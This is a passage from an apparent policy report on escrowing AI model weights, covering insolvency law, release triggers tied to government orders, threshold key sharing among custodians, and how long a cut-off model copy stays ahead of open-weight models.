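- Another part of the Code restricts clauses that change a contract solely because one side is bankrupt. In 2007 Raymond found no clear answer on whether this could block a release triggered only by the filing. He recommends also naming events such as a failure to provide support.

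Model weights probably qualify for section 365(n), because its definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, and vendors keep their weights secret. The customer's contract may be a bigger problem, because someone who pays for answers through an API has arguably bought a service and holds no licence to the weights. An escrow agreement for weights should therefore grant a licence at signing but forbid the customer to use it until the escrow agent releases the weights.

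England has no such rule. Knapper, Thorn and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explain that a liquidator, who winds up a company, can disclaim a burdensome contract. An administrator, who may be trying to rescue the company, cannot disclaim the contract but can stop performing it. The customer then becomes an unsecured creditor, and unsecured creditors usually recover little. Covington thinks a customer can keep using its licence after a disclaimer as long as it meets its own obligations. Knapper and colleagues suggest putting maintenance in a separate contract, so that the licence contains few duties for a liquidator to escape.

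A sale could do more damage in England. Someone who buys the software in good faith without knowing about a licence may not be bound by it, and the UK has no register where a customer could record a software licence to warn buyers. A customer should write to the administrator and any likely bidders as soon as the vendor fails.

English law also has an anti-deprivation principle, which stops companies from agreeing in advance to put assets beyond their creditors' reach if they become insolvent. Knapper and colleagues think an insolvency practitioner would be more likely to use it against the customer's right to use the code than against the release itself. The customer could then have the files but no legal right to use them. They recommend paying a fair price for access, leaving ownership with the vendor, and including release events that can occur before insolvency.

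In Germany, the insolvency administrator chooses whether to continue a licence, and a contract can't restrict that choice beforehand. If the administrator refuses, the customer has only an unsecured claim.

An EU directive that entered into force in April 2026 has begun to bring some national insolvency rules closer together. Member states have until January 2029 to put it into their own laws, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Directive harmonising insolvency rules across Member States entered into force*. The European Parliament's *Harmonising certain aspects of insolvency law* explains that contracts essential to a failing company's business will pass to the buyer without the other side's consent when the company arranges a quick sale. This could keep a customer's service running under a new owner, but it doesn't give the customer a right to obtain the escrow deposit.

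A customer of a leading American vendor would most likely deal with section 365(n), the most favorable of these regimes to licensees. A Mistral customer would need advice on French law.

### Escrow for hosted software

When a hosted product shuts down, the customer loses the program, the support and often its own data. With only the source code, the customer would need weeks to rebuild the system. Escode's escrow list for hosted products therefore includes recent copies of the customer's data, scripts that recreate the servers, and administrator logins to the vendor's cloud accounts. Its quickest option is a complete second copy of the system, kept dormant until needed.

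Escrow London's two templates show the main approaches. Under the American template, the custodian holds the logins to the vendor's cloud accounts, and after a release the customer can take over those accounts or copy their contents. Under the British template, the vendor gives the custodian the code, system images and deployment scripts, and regularly copies the customer's database to a server the custodian maintains.

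Taking over the accounts is faster because the system is already in place, but the cloud provider has to cooperate. The American template makes the whole arrangement subject to that provider's agreement. This approach suits a small vendor much better than a large AI company, whose cloud accounts serve all its customers and may hold its most valuable models. OpenAI, for example, seems very unlikely to deposit the passwords to such accounts.

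Escrow firms cite EU financial regulation as a reason to buy their services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risk that an important technology supplier fails. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* notes that this includes contract terms on exit strategies, and Escode presents escrow as the technical means of carrying out such a strategy. Escrow can be part of an exit plan, but a bank could also prepare to switch to another supplier. For a bank that uses a closed AI model, a switch it has tested in advance is currently the more realistic exit, because the AI escrow that custodians sell seldom includes such a model.

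### What "AI escrow" contains

Custodians have extended their products to AI. Escode's list of materials for an AI deposit includes model weights, descriptions of the training data, training settings and hardware requirements. Ryan and Sweet, who work for the custodian SES Secure, emphasise in *Software Escrow* (2024) that a deposit needs both the code and the data behind the model. These deposits make sense for a company that trained its own model, such as a firm selling software to read medical scans. The company owns the weights, so an ordinary escrow agreement needs only modest changes to cover them.

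Most AI applications, however, use another developer's model. For these, Escode would hold the access keys to the model. The keys work only while the model's developer accepts them, so they could help if the application's maker went bankrupt, but not if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped the service.

Codekeeper states in *AI escrow* that a customer can't deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider. The page is easy to misread on this point because it lists "Models" as one of five layers in a full deposit and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms for that layer. The deposit can contain the prompts, the settings, the agents and workflows built around the model, and any fine-tuned versions that are the depositor's to give. Fine-tuned versions of a closed model may add little to the deposit, because those tuned through the vendor's service usually stay on the vendor's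 servers.

Neither Codekeeper nor Escode names a frontier developer that has deposited its own weights. Codekeeper suggests release events that would interest a customer of such a developer, including large price rises, the retirement of a model version and a sustained fall in quality. But the developer would have to agree to them, and an application company can't agree on its behalf.

Codekeeper charges from $599 a month for one AI application, or $1,019 with up to four test rebuilds a year. For $1,799, it also offers to keep the hosting and model services behind the application paid for and running while the customer recovers. This is a reasonable way to prepare for the failure of a company like Builder.ai, an app-building firm once valued at $1.5 billion that became insolvent in 2025. Its customers needed their applications back, but the large models on the market were still available.

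The prompts and workflows would also help if the model's developer cut off access, since the customer could connect them to an open-weight model. The customer would have to adapt them, because a prompt written for one model can work badly with another. A customer who buys escrow for this purpose should check which model the test rebuild used. If it used the usual closed model through a valid account, the test didn't cover a cutoff, and the customer should repeat it with that account switched off.

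## Designing an escrow for model weights

Ordinary escrow protects customers when a vendor fails or stops supporting them. In June 2026 Anthropic was solvent and wanted the business, but an order stopped it from serving a customer in Paris. An escrow for that situation has to work even if a government orders the vendor to block it, so every step that needs the vendor's help has to happen before the order arrives.

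No frontier developer appears to have publicly agreed to deposit its weights on such terms, and nobody seems to have published a full design, though a few works describe parts of one.

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also advise states to store the weights of open-weight or ordinarily licensed models locally as a fallback, because a government can shut off a hosted service as easily as an API.

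*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a mechanism called model locking. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could deploy the model until an outside oversight body supplied a key. Model locking is meant to prevent the deployment of dangerous models, but an escrow meant to assure an ally of access to a useful model would also need someone other than the developer to control a key.

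*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes escrow between governments. The United States would deposit assets and forfeit them if it broke a promise not to exploit an overwhelming AI advantage over its rivals. The paper concedes that such mechanisms are well outside standard policy. Depositing weights for allies would change incentives similarly. Washington could still cut an ally off, but it would gain less because the ally would then get the model anyway.

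The word "escrow" can also be misleading. The software design site sysdesign-wiki uses it to describe how Slack ran Anthropic's models in early 2023, inside Slack's own Amazon cloud environment but with weights that Slack's staff couldn't read. This protected Slack's data and Anthropic's weights, but it didn't oblige anyone to release anything.

### Microsoft's Swiss repository

The nearest precedent, which covers software, is one of five commitments to Europe that Microsoft announced on 30 April 2025. That commitment, to uphold the continent's digital resilience, includes two promises about a forced suspension.

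In its Digital Resilience Commitment, Microsoft promises to use every legal means, including going to court, to contest any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. The company said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would bind Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. As evidence that it would follow through, it cited four lawsuits it had filed against the US government during the Obama administration.

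Under the other, Microsoft would designate European partners to keep services running if it lost and a court required it to suspend them. It would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give the partners the legal rights to use the code for this purpose. Microsoft said it was already making such arrangements for Bleu in France and for Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP that is building a similar cloud for the German public sector. It would seek further arrangements for its own public data centres in Europe.

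Microsoft's commitment has most of the parts of an escrow, and its release event is one that ordinary agreements leave out. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that the resilience commitment was in all relevant government contracts and that its European board was in place. It still wrote "We will store" about the repository, as it had ten months earlier, so it is unclear whether it has deposited anything. Neither announcement names an operator for the repository or describes any testing of its contents.

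For a customer worried about AI models, the wording has three gaps:

- Microsoft promised to deposit "code", and neither announcement mentions model weights. A partner could perhaps rebuild part of Azure from the repository, but not a model that Azure sells. Microsoft would presumably also need OpenAI's consent to deposit OpenAI's models.
- The partners step in if "a court" requires a suspension. The June order was a letter from a cabinet secretary. Microsoft might fight such a letter until a court upheld it and only then call on its partners, by which time customers could have been without the service for months.
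- Both promises are about suspending services or cloud operations. In June the legal duty fell on Anthropic, and customers of the big clouds lost Fable 5 while the data centres kept running. Microsoft could reasonably have said that nobody had suspended its cloud.

Critics have mostly disputed the premise of Microsoft's pledge. Meinhardt and colleagues think the company's European services remain exposed to US law, and the French AI and Digital Council doubts that local hosting would prevent a shutdown. These are good reasons not to rely on the pledge as it stands, but it is a useful draft. A government renewing a large contract could ask Microsoft to name the weights of particular models, replace "a court" with "any authority", and count the forced withdrawal of a model as a suspension.

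### What to put in the vault

A deposit of weights alone would leave the customer with a lot of work. The table lists what a ministry would need to restore something close to the service it had.

| Item | What it does | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in the precision the vendor normally serves | They are the model | There is nothing to run |
| Tokenizer and configuration files | The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number; the configuration describes the model's layout | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces gibberish, or won't load |
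| Serving code | Loads the weights and answers requests | Engineers must write their own for a design they have never seen |
| Safety filters | Check questions and answers | Only the refusals built into the weights remain |
| Standing instructions and tool settings | Shape how the model behaves in the vendor's product | Applications built on the product may break |
| Test questions with recorded answers | Let staff check the restored model | Staff can't easily tell a damaged copy from a good one |
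| The customer's own fine-tuned versions | Do specialised work | The customer has to repeat the tuning, if it can |

The serving code is likely to cause the most trouble. A vendor writes it for its own machines, so a model that runs on Google's in-house chips may have no version for a ministry's Nvidia accelerators. The agreement should name the hardware on which the deposit must run. If vendors object that their serving code contains valuable techniques for running models cheaply, they could deposit a slower, simpler version, which would be enough for an emergency.

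The vendor and its government will care most about the filters. If Fable 5's weights were deposited without its filters, for example, the beneficiary would get something closer to Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected partners. The package should therefore decrypt only on a machine that is running the filters, as verified by the attestation methods vendors already use on customers' sites.

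The escrow can leave out training data and training code. A ministry doesn't need them to keep using the current version, and asking for them as well as the model would make the developer much more likely to refuse. Codekeeper includes training data in its general description of AI escrow, and a company that wanted to build the next version would need it.

### Where to keep it, and how fresh

Storing the weights in the United States offers no protection against a US government order. Storing them in Switzerland is better because a US official can't directly instruct a Swiss custodian, but sending the weights to the ministry would still be a re-export under US law. A commercial custodian with American clients might well obey a US order anyway. NCC Group's standard terms, for example, allow it to do so.

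The fastest arrangement is to store the encrypted package on the machines that would run it, in the ministry's building, with a second copy elsewhere in case of fire. In a crisis, the ministry would then need only the key. Storing the files there would give the ministry unlimited time to attack them, but if the encryption is sound, that time would help very little without the key.

Local storage doesn't solve the legal problem. US regulations exempt some end-to-end encrypted files stored abroad from the definition of an export, but only if no third party receives the means to decrypt them. Giving parts of the key to foreign custodians would probably lose that exemption. When they deposit the weights, the parties should therefore seek a licence that covers storing them, distributing the key and releasing the weights later.

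The organisations that hold the key matter more than the one that stores the files. A central bank, a national cybersecurity agency or a public notary can have a duty under its own country's law to release its part of the key when the conditions are met. A private escrow firm can promise the same, but its contract may limit its liability to a year's fees. But public bodies are more exposed to diplomatic pressure, so a mixture of public and private key holders is sensible.

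Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter came. Under Escrow London's American template, a vendor has 20 business days after signing to make its first deposit, so a customer on those terms could have had nothing in escrow. The ministry can avoid this by not relying on a version for important work until its deposit is complete. The custodian can keep the current version and the one before it and destroy anything older, so that a thief could take at most two versions. Filters change more often than weights, but they are smaller and easier to replace.

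### Checking a deposit that nobody may read

Iron Mountain found most of the software deposits it analysed to be incomplete, and a deposit of weights could fail just as easily. The parties could test it like this:

1. The vendor encrypts the package and gives everyone a checksum of the encrypted files.
2. Inspectors load the files onto a machine with confidential computing. The machine recalculates the checksum, which confirms that the package under test is the one in the vault.
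3. The key holders supply their parts of the key. The machine assembles it in protected memory.
4. The customer puts the same questions to the deposited model and to the vendor's live service, and graders compare the answers without knowing which is which.
5. The inspectors switch the machine off and destroy its storage while the vendor watches.

The customer should choose the questions on the day of the test, so that the vendor can't prepare a weaker model to pass. If a substitute gives clearly worse answers to 5 per cent of questions, the chance that at least one of 100 questions exposes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Real comparisons are harder because a model seldom answers twice in the same words, so several hundred questions would be safer.

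Vendors have accepted similar inspections. Microsoft lets qualified government authorities review its source code in secure Transparency Centers, including one in Ireland.

The weights are most at risk during a full test of the escrow deposit, because they are then in readable form outside the vendor's normal systems. One full test for each major version is probably enough. The parties can rehearse the rest of the procedure more often by sealing and releasing an open-weight model. These rehearsals would show whether the custodians can be reached and whether the hardware is large enough, without exposing anything secret.

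### Which events open the vault

Insolvency and abandonment can come straight from an ordinary escrow agreement. A government order needs its own clause, which might require all of the following:

- For 30 days in a row, the customer has had no access to the model or to another from the same vendor that does about as well on agreed tests.
- The cause is an order, letter, sanction or request from a government other than the customer's own.
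- The restriction treats foreign users worse than users in the vendor's country.
- The customer hasn't broken its contract.

The length of the waiting period can decide whether the weights are released. A 14-day clause would have allowed the release of Fable 5 on 26 June, five days before it returned, while a 30-day clause would have prevented it. The condition about other models might also have prevented it, since Anthropic's older ones never stopped working. A customer that can't manage for 30 days needs a different fallback for that period, and probably needs one anyway.

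The condition about foreign users is there because the government may be right. If officials withdraw a model from everyone because it helps people build weapons, copies should not be released abroad a month later. But the panel applying this condition would have to read the order itself, not just check who lost the service. In June, Anthropic disabled its models for Americans too, although the letter restricted only foreigners. The partial lifting on 26 June would have been an easier case, because only American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

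The ordinary release procedure also needs changing. Under Escrow London's template, a vendor can delay a release with one signed certificate, and a government that has forbidden the service can tell the vendor to sign it. When the vendor deposits the weights, it should therefore waive its right to object to a release after such a ban. Its instructions to the custodians should be irrevocable for the same reason. A small panel, with a neutral chair and members both sides have chosen in advance, could decide whether to release the weights within ten days, based on the documents.

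A release can be temporary. The ministry could agree to stop using the copy and let inspectors reseal it once normal access has lasted for, say, 60 days. The ministry would lose little by agreeing to this, and the vendor is more likely to sign if it can expect to get its customer back.

### Splitting the key

If one custodian holds the whole key, a single government can block the release of the weights, and a single theft can release them. Threshold key sharing divides control among several custodians. The vendor splits the key into several shares and sets a threshold, say three. Any three shares reveal the key, but one or two reveal nothing about it.

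The usual way to split a secret among several holders, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 42. The vendor picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as 42 + 3x + 2x², and gives each holder one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the curve has the values 47, 56, 69 and 86. The first three holders can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Two holders cannot recover it, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

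Now suppose the threshold is three, and that some holders are in the United States and refuse to help after an American order. The remaining holders are in allied countries, and each complies with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All these figures are invented. With three allied holders, every one of them has to comply, and the chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With four, the release succeeds if all four comply or if exactly three do:

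0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.8192, or 82 per cent.

An extra holder also gives thieves and corrupt officials another target. Leaving aside the American shares, suppose each allied holder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving up its share through theft, bribery or an order from its own government.

| Allied holders | Chance of release when it is justified | Chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
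| 3 | 51% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 82% | about 1 in 2,080 |
| 5 | 94% | about 1 in 860 |

Adding a fourth holder makes a wrongful release almost four times as likely, though still rare. Most customers would think this a good trade, but the vendor might not, because it bears most of the loss from a wrongful release.

The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the holders act independently. Their governments belong to the same alliances, buy the same weapons and would come under pressure from Washington at the same time. Suppose that heavy pressure comes in one case out of four and cuts each holder's probability of complying to 0.2, while without pressure everyone complies. Each holder's average probability of complying is still 0.8, but the chance of release is now 75 per cent with three holders and 76 per cent with four, so the fourth adds almost nothing. Under heavy pressure, four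 holders succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, and heavy pressure is what a customer would expect once the US government has decided to enforce its order.

Choosing holders with different weaknesses would therefore help more than recruiting more of the same kind, which is a poor remedy. The holders could be, for example, a bank that depends on dollars, a public body that doesn't, and an agency in a country outside the alliance. A law that obliges a holder to release its share also helps, since an official can then tell Washington that they have no choice.

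The ministry could hold a share itself. If it always complies, only two of the other three holders have to agree, and the chance of release rises to 90 per cent if the holders are independent. But a ministry that wanted to cheat would also need only two accomplices. If each of the other holders has a 5 per cent chance of helping it cheat, the chance that at least two would is about 1 in 140.

A customer reviewing a vendor's proposal should first count the shares held outside the vendor's country. If five holders have one share each and three of them are American, a threshold of three gives the US government a veto. American holders can still help in a bankruptcy, when nobody has forbidden it.

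The holders should receive fresh shares every year or so. Dividing the same key again along a new random curve makes any stolen old share useless, as long as the other holders destroy their old shares.

### Four objections

The most obvious objection to escrow is that the home government can forbid the deposit, and no clause in a private contract can override such a ban. However, Washington has once written rules for keeping closed weights abroad. Its diffusion rule of January 2025 placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

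That rule is gone, and its replacement is unclear. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration's new framework for AI models was still unpublished in October, and that it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could affect open-weight models, so a Chinese developer might need similar permission.

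A government that allows one deposit can still forbid the next, but it would struggle to recover a copy already in an ally's vault without the ally's cooperation. This is a strong reason to deposit weights early, and also a reason for Washington to hesitate to allow deposits.

Escrow requires less of a developer than the alternatives a worried government might demand. In normal times the model stays on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can monitor misuse and update the filters, and the customer can't read the weights unless a release event occurs. Developers may still object that they gain little, since one that can sell all its computing power at home has no obvious need to send its main asset to Bern. But some customers will buy less without escrow. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that if exporters can't make a tenable offer, middle powers may invest in domestic models instead,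 even unwisely, and the exporters will lose the sales.

An escrow holding model weights would also attract thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced protected computing systems depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights.

This is a serious problem for a model in use, but a vault can stay offline and switched off. Someone who steals the encrypted files still needs three shares from three institutions. A dormant deposit is probably much safer than the vendor's own servers, which have to hold readable weights all day. The weights are more exposed during the test and after a release, when the ministry also runs the model. *AI Security Priorities* proposes special hardware modules that would keep custody of the weights, which would help in both periods.

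Released weights are useless without hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient" and estimate that a domestic system for running models costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer can stockpile the weights and chips that produce AI capability, although Leicht argues that nobody can stockpile the capability itself, because each answer takes fresh computing power.

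Keeping chips idle in case the escrowed weights are released is expensive, so the customer should buy machines that run an open-weight model in ordinary times and switch to the escrowed model after a release. Several allied governments could share a site with these machines. It would support their most important offices, but it couldn't replace a commercial cloud for a whole economy.

The hardware objection seems the easiest to meet, because a government can solve it with money. The home government's veto is much harder to deal with, and it means diplomats would have to negotiate the design.

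### The price of agreement

In a rough calculation, a vendor that values its model at $10 billion and thinks the vault adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft would expect to lose $10 million a year. To cover that, it might charge ten governments sharing the deposit $1 million each, plus the costs of storage and inspection. If the vendor puts the added risk at 1 percentage point, the bill rises to $100 million a year, and most governments would do better to spend the money on chips and an open-weight model. Spending on the vault's security could therefore pay for itself by lowering the fee.

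An escrow with one vendor is worth less to buyers who can switch to another vendor's model, so they shouldn't pay as much for it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued during the June suspension that Europe was not much worse off, since other American models remained available and most work didn't need the best one. The escrow is worth more if an order could cut off all the American vendors at once, or if the customer uses that vendor's model for something the others do badly.

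Customers can also offer computing power. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic had agreed by May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. A country that could offer a large data centre with cheap electricity and quick planning permission would have something such a vendor badly wants. Governments could also commit to buying together for several years, on condition that the vendor deposits its weights in escrow.

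The US government, by contrast, would probably ask for guarantees that the weights won't reach China, a high standard of security, the vendor's filters, and the right to inspect. Allies have accepted similar conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, for its planned five-gigawatt AI campus, the United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

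In return, Washington would get customers who trust American AI enough to build on it. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* points to the contradiction in promoting exports of the full American AI stack while refusing foreigners the most advanced models. The American AI Exports Program, the federal scheme for selling complete AI packages abroad, would be a natural place to resolve that contradiction. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) found the program still in its inception phase in August, after the Commerce Department spent the spring collecting proposals, so there may be time to add a continuity term.

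Even proposals sympathetic to the programme leave this gap. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" and cites the Iranian strikes that knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the Emirates. It recommends backups across borders, confidential computing and a choice of open-weight models. Backups protect against missiles, and confidential computing protects data, but neither keeps a closed model available after an American order. A release licence, granted when the consortium signs the sale, would do more to keep it available than any of these measures.

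Allies could also put pressure on the United States. The machines and components behind advanced chips come from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and AI Frontiers doubts that the United States can keep restricting models while it depends on these countries. An open threat could easily provoke the cutoff it was meant to prevent. It seems wiser for the allies to promise not to interrupt the supply and servicing of chip-making equipment in return for a US promise not to interrupt access to models it has already sold.

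*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a similar bargain for extreme AI risks, based on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Under that treaty, states accepted restrictions in exchange for a promise of peaceful technology. Stauffacher mainly wants to share open models, not closed ones in vaults. He warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear promise went largely unfulfilled, and concludes that access has to be real, funded and early. For an escrow, "early" would mean giving the ally the encrypted files when it takes on the security obligations.

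In *Access is Not Safety*, the European researchers Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access gives a country no influence over how a model is trained, and propose that mid-sized economies build their own models together instead. They cite the alarming behaviour that the UK AI Security Institute saw in Mythos 5 in July. A ministry with a copy released from escrow would inherit any such fault and have no developer to ask for help. But the researchers also acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the operating AI computing power of the United States, so a joint developer would take years to offer a comparable model. Weights held in escrow could serve as a backup for part of that time.

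In the most likely first agreement, a vendor would deposit its previous-generation model, rather than its newest, for a few close allies. The files would be kept on government premises, and the release licence would be issued at the start. Washington would keep control of the model it worries about most, and the vendor would risk only a model that is already losing value. Even in the worst case, the allies would have a model of a quality they had recently been content to pay for.

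The US government could still revoke the licence in a crisis, and the key holders would have to choose between honouring their own agreement and obeying the new order. The allies should therefore ask for a written agreement between governments as well as a licence for the company. Revoking the licence would then mean breaking a promise to an ally, which a commerce secretary may find harder to do quickly.

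## How long a cut-off copy stays useful

A frozen copy gives much the same answers in its third year as in its first week, but models elsewhere improve, its hardware wears out, and the facts it learned in training go out of date. A customer deciding how much to spend on custody needs a rough estimate of how many months of advantage it is buying.

### How fast newer models pull ahead

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. If an agency had frozen the best model of October 2025, its copy would, 13 months later, have completed one project for every 16 or 17 that the newest model did. Anthropic also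 reported only about 21 per cent for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of closed model makes a large difference too.

A second measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. The evaluation group METR estimates this length for AI models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data and finds that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. On this trend, if a frozen copy started at the frontier, the newest closed models after t months can handle tasks 2^(t/5.5) times as long as the copy can. The ratio is about 2 after six months, 4.5 after a year and 20 after two years.

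Other skills have improved at a similar pace. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the top score on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

None of this makes the copy worse at work it already does well. A ministry that uses a model to summarise case files will get the same summaries after a cutoff. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks of under eight hours.

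The copy loses value much faster when the customer has an opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. They call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", though they think much defensive work, including log triage and code review, doesn't need a frontier model.

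### How far open-weight models trail

A customer with suitable machines can always run an open-weight model instead. As protection against a cutoff, a frozen closed copy is therefore worth the extra trouble only while it outperforms the best open-weight model the customer could use.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index and averages the result over several months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests and keeps some of them private so that developers can't train on them. It has published general evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the later GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's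 GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* each give an estimate for cybersecurity alone.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days, or 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days, or 6 months |
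| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average for the best open models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The range of three to eight months partly reflects different models and dates. The gap also grows each day after an open model's release, because the released model does not change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

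The gap shows no clear trend. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and has since found a smaller one, but Epoch AI's overall average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### The L minus D rule

A customer's copy stays ahead of the best open-weight model for L − D months after the cutoff, where L is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed model, and D is the number of months by which the copy trails it on the day of the cutoff. After t months, the best open-weight model can do what the best closed model could do L months earlier, so it catches up with the copy when t − L = −D. If open-weight models trail by eight months and the copy was already four months behind at the cutoff, its lead lasts four months.

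We can check this against the events of 2026. Suppose a ministry had installed Fable 5 before the order of 12 June, when the model was three days old and D was practically zero. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was better than Fable 5, and Ergo reached about the same level as Fable 5 on 1 December. The ministry's lead would have lasted less than five months, or a little under six if it refused to use Chinese models.

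Few customers could get a model that fresh. Vendors don't publish how far their on-premises editions trail their newest models, but the release dates in Epoch AI's data give some idea when set against the deliveries already described:

- OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and delivered it to Los Alamos in May, so it was about a month old.
- The versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in Epoch AI's data date from 17 June 2025. Gemini went on general sale for air-gapped sites ten weeks later.
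- Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and made it generally available on the air-gapped platform in October, about five months later.

A model's age can understate D, because a vendor may install something weaker than its best. Google put Gemini 3.5 Flash on its air-gapped platform in October, when the model was about five months old. It scores about 156 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored in February, so its ability was closer to eight months behind, though Epoch AI's margins of error are wide. Raschka's figures put the original Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, level with closed models from about April. An air-gapped customer that chose Gemini in October therefore probably had no lead over the best open-weight model. A customer that excluded Chinese models may have kept a lead until Ergo came out in December.

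D also grows between deliveries. If each edition is five months behind on arrival and a new one comes every six months, D is between five and eleven months at a cutoff, and eight on average.

| | D = 1 month | D = 4 months | D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3 months | 2 months' lead | Open model already ahead by 1 month | Open model already ahead by 5 months |
| L = 6 months | 5 months' lead | 2 months' lead | Open model already ahead by 2 months |
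| L = 8 months | 7 months' lead | 4 months' lead | No lead |

The customer can negotiate D but has little control over L. A clause that requires the vendor to deliver its strongest model within, for example, two months of release would improve continuity more than extending the licence by a year. By the same reasoning, an escrow that holds only the vendor's previous generation is less useful, because a free model might well be just as good by the time a 30-day waiting period had passed and the custodians had released the key.

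### Where the rule misleads

The gap varies a lot between tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 practically level with the best American models on school mathematics competitions, where nearly all of them scored above 95 per cent. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. British and American government testers found a similar split for Kimi K3 in July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, which no open model had done before, but it did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 browser flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20.

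Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks but eight to ten on the private ones. A customer's own work is like a private test, so the higher figure may be safer for planning. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a somewhat longer gap on long attack exercises than on narrow tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is AISI's.

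L could also shrink while the copy is waiting. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer that learns from a rival's answers will find it easier to follow closely than to overtake.

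Switching also takes time, because staff have to adapt prompts, checks and database connections written for one model, and the replacement needs security approval. If switching takes three months, the customer has to keep using the frozen copy for those three months, even where L − D is zero or negative. A copy that is no better than the free alternative is therefore still useful during the switch, particularly to a customer that hasn't prepared the alternative in advance.

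Politics may decide which open models a customer can use. The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. The committee also warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if the United States starts to regulate which foreign open models its allies may run, it could control both an ally's closed model and its fallback.

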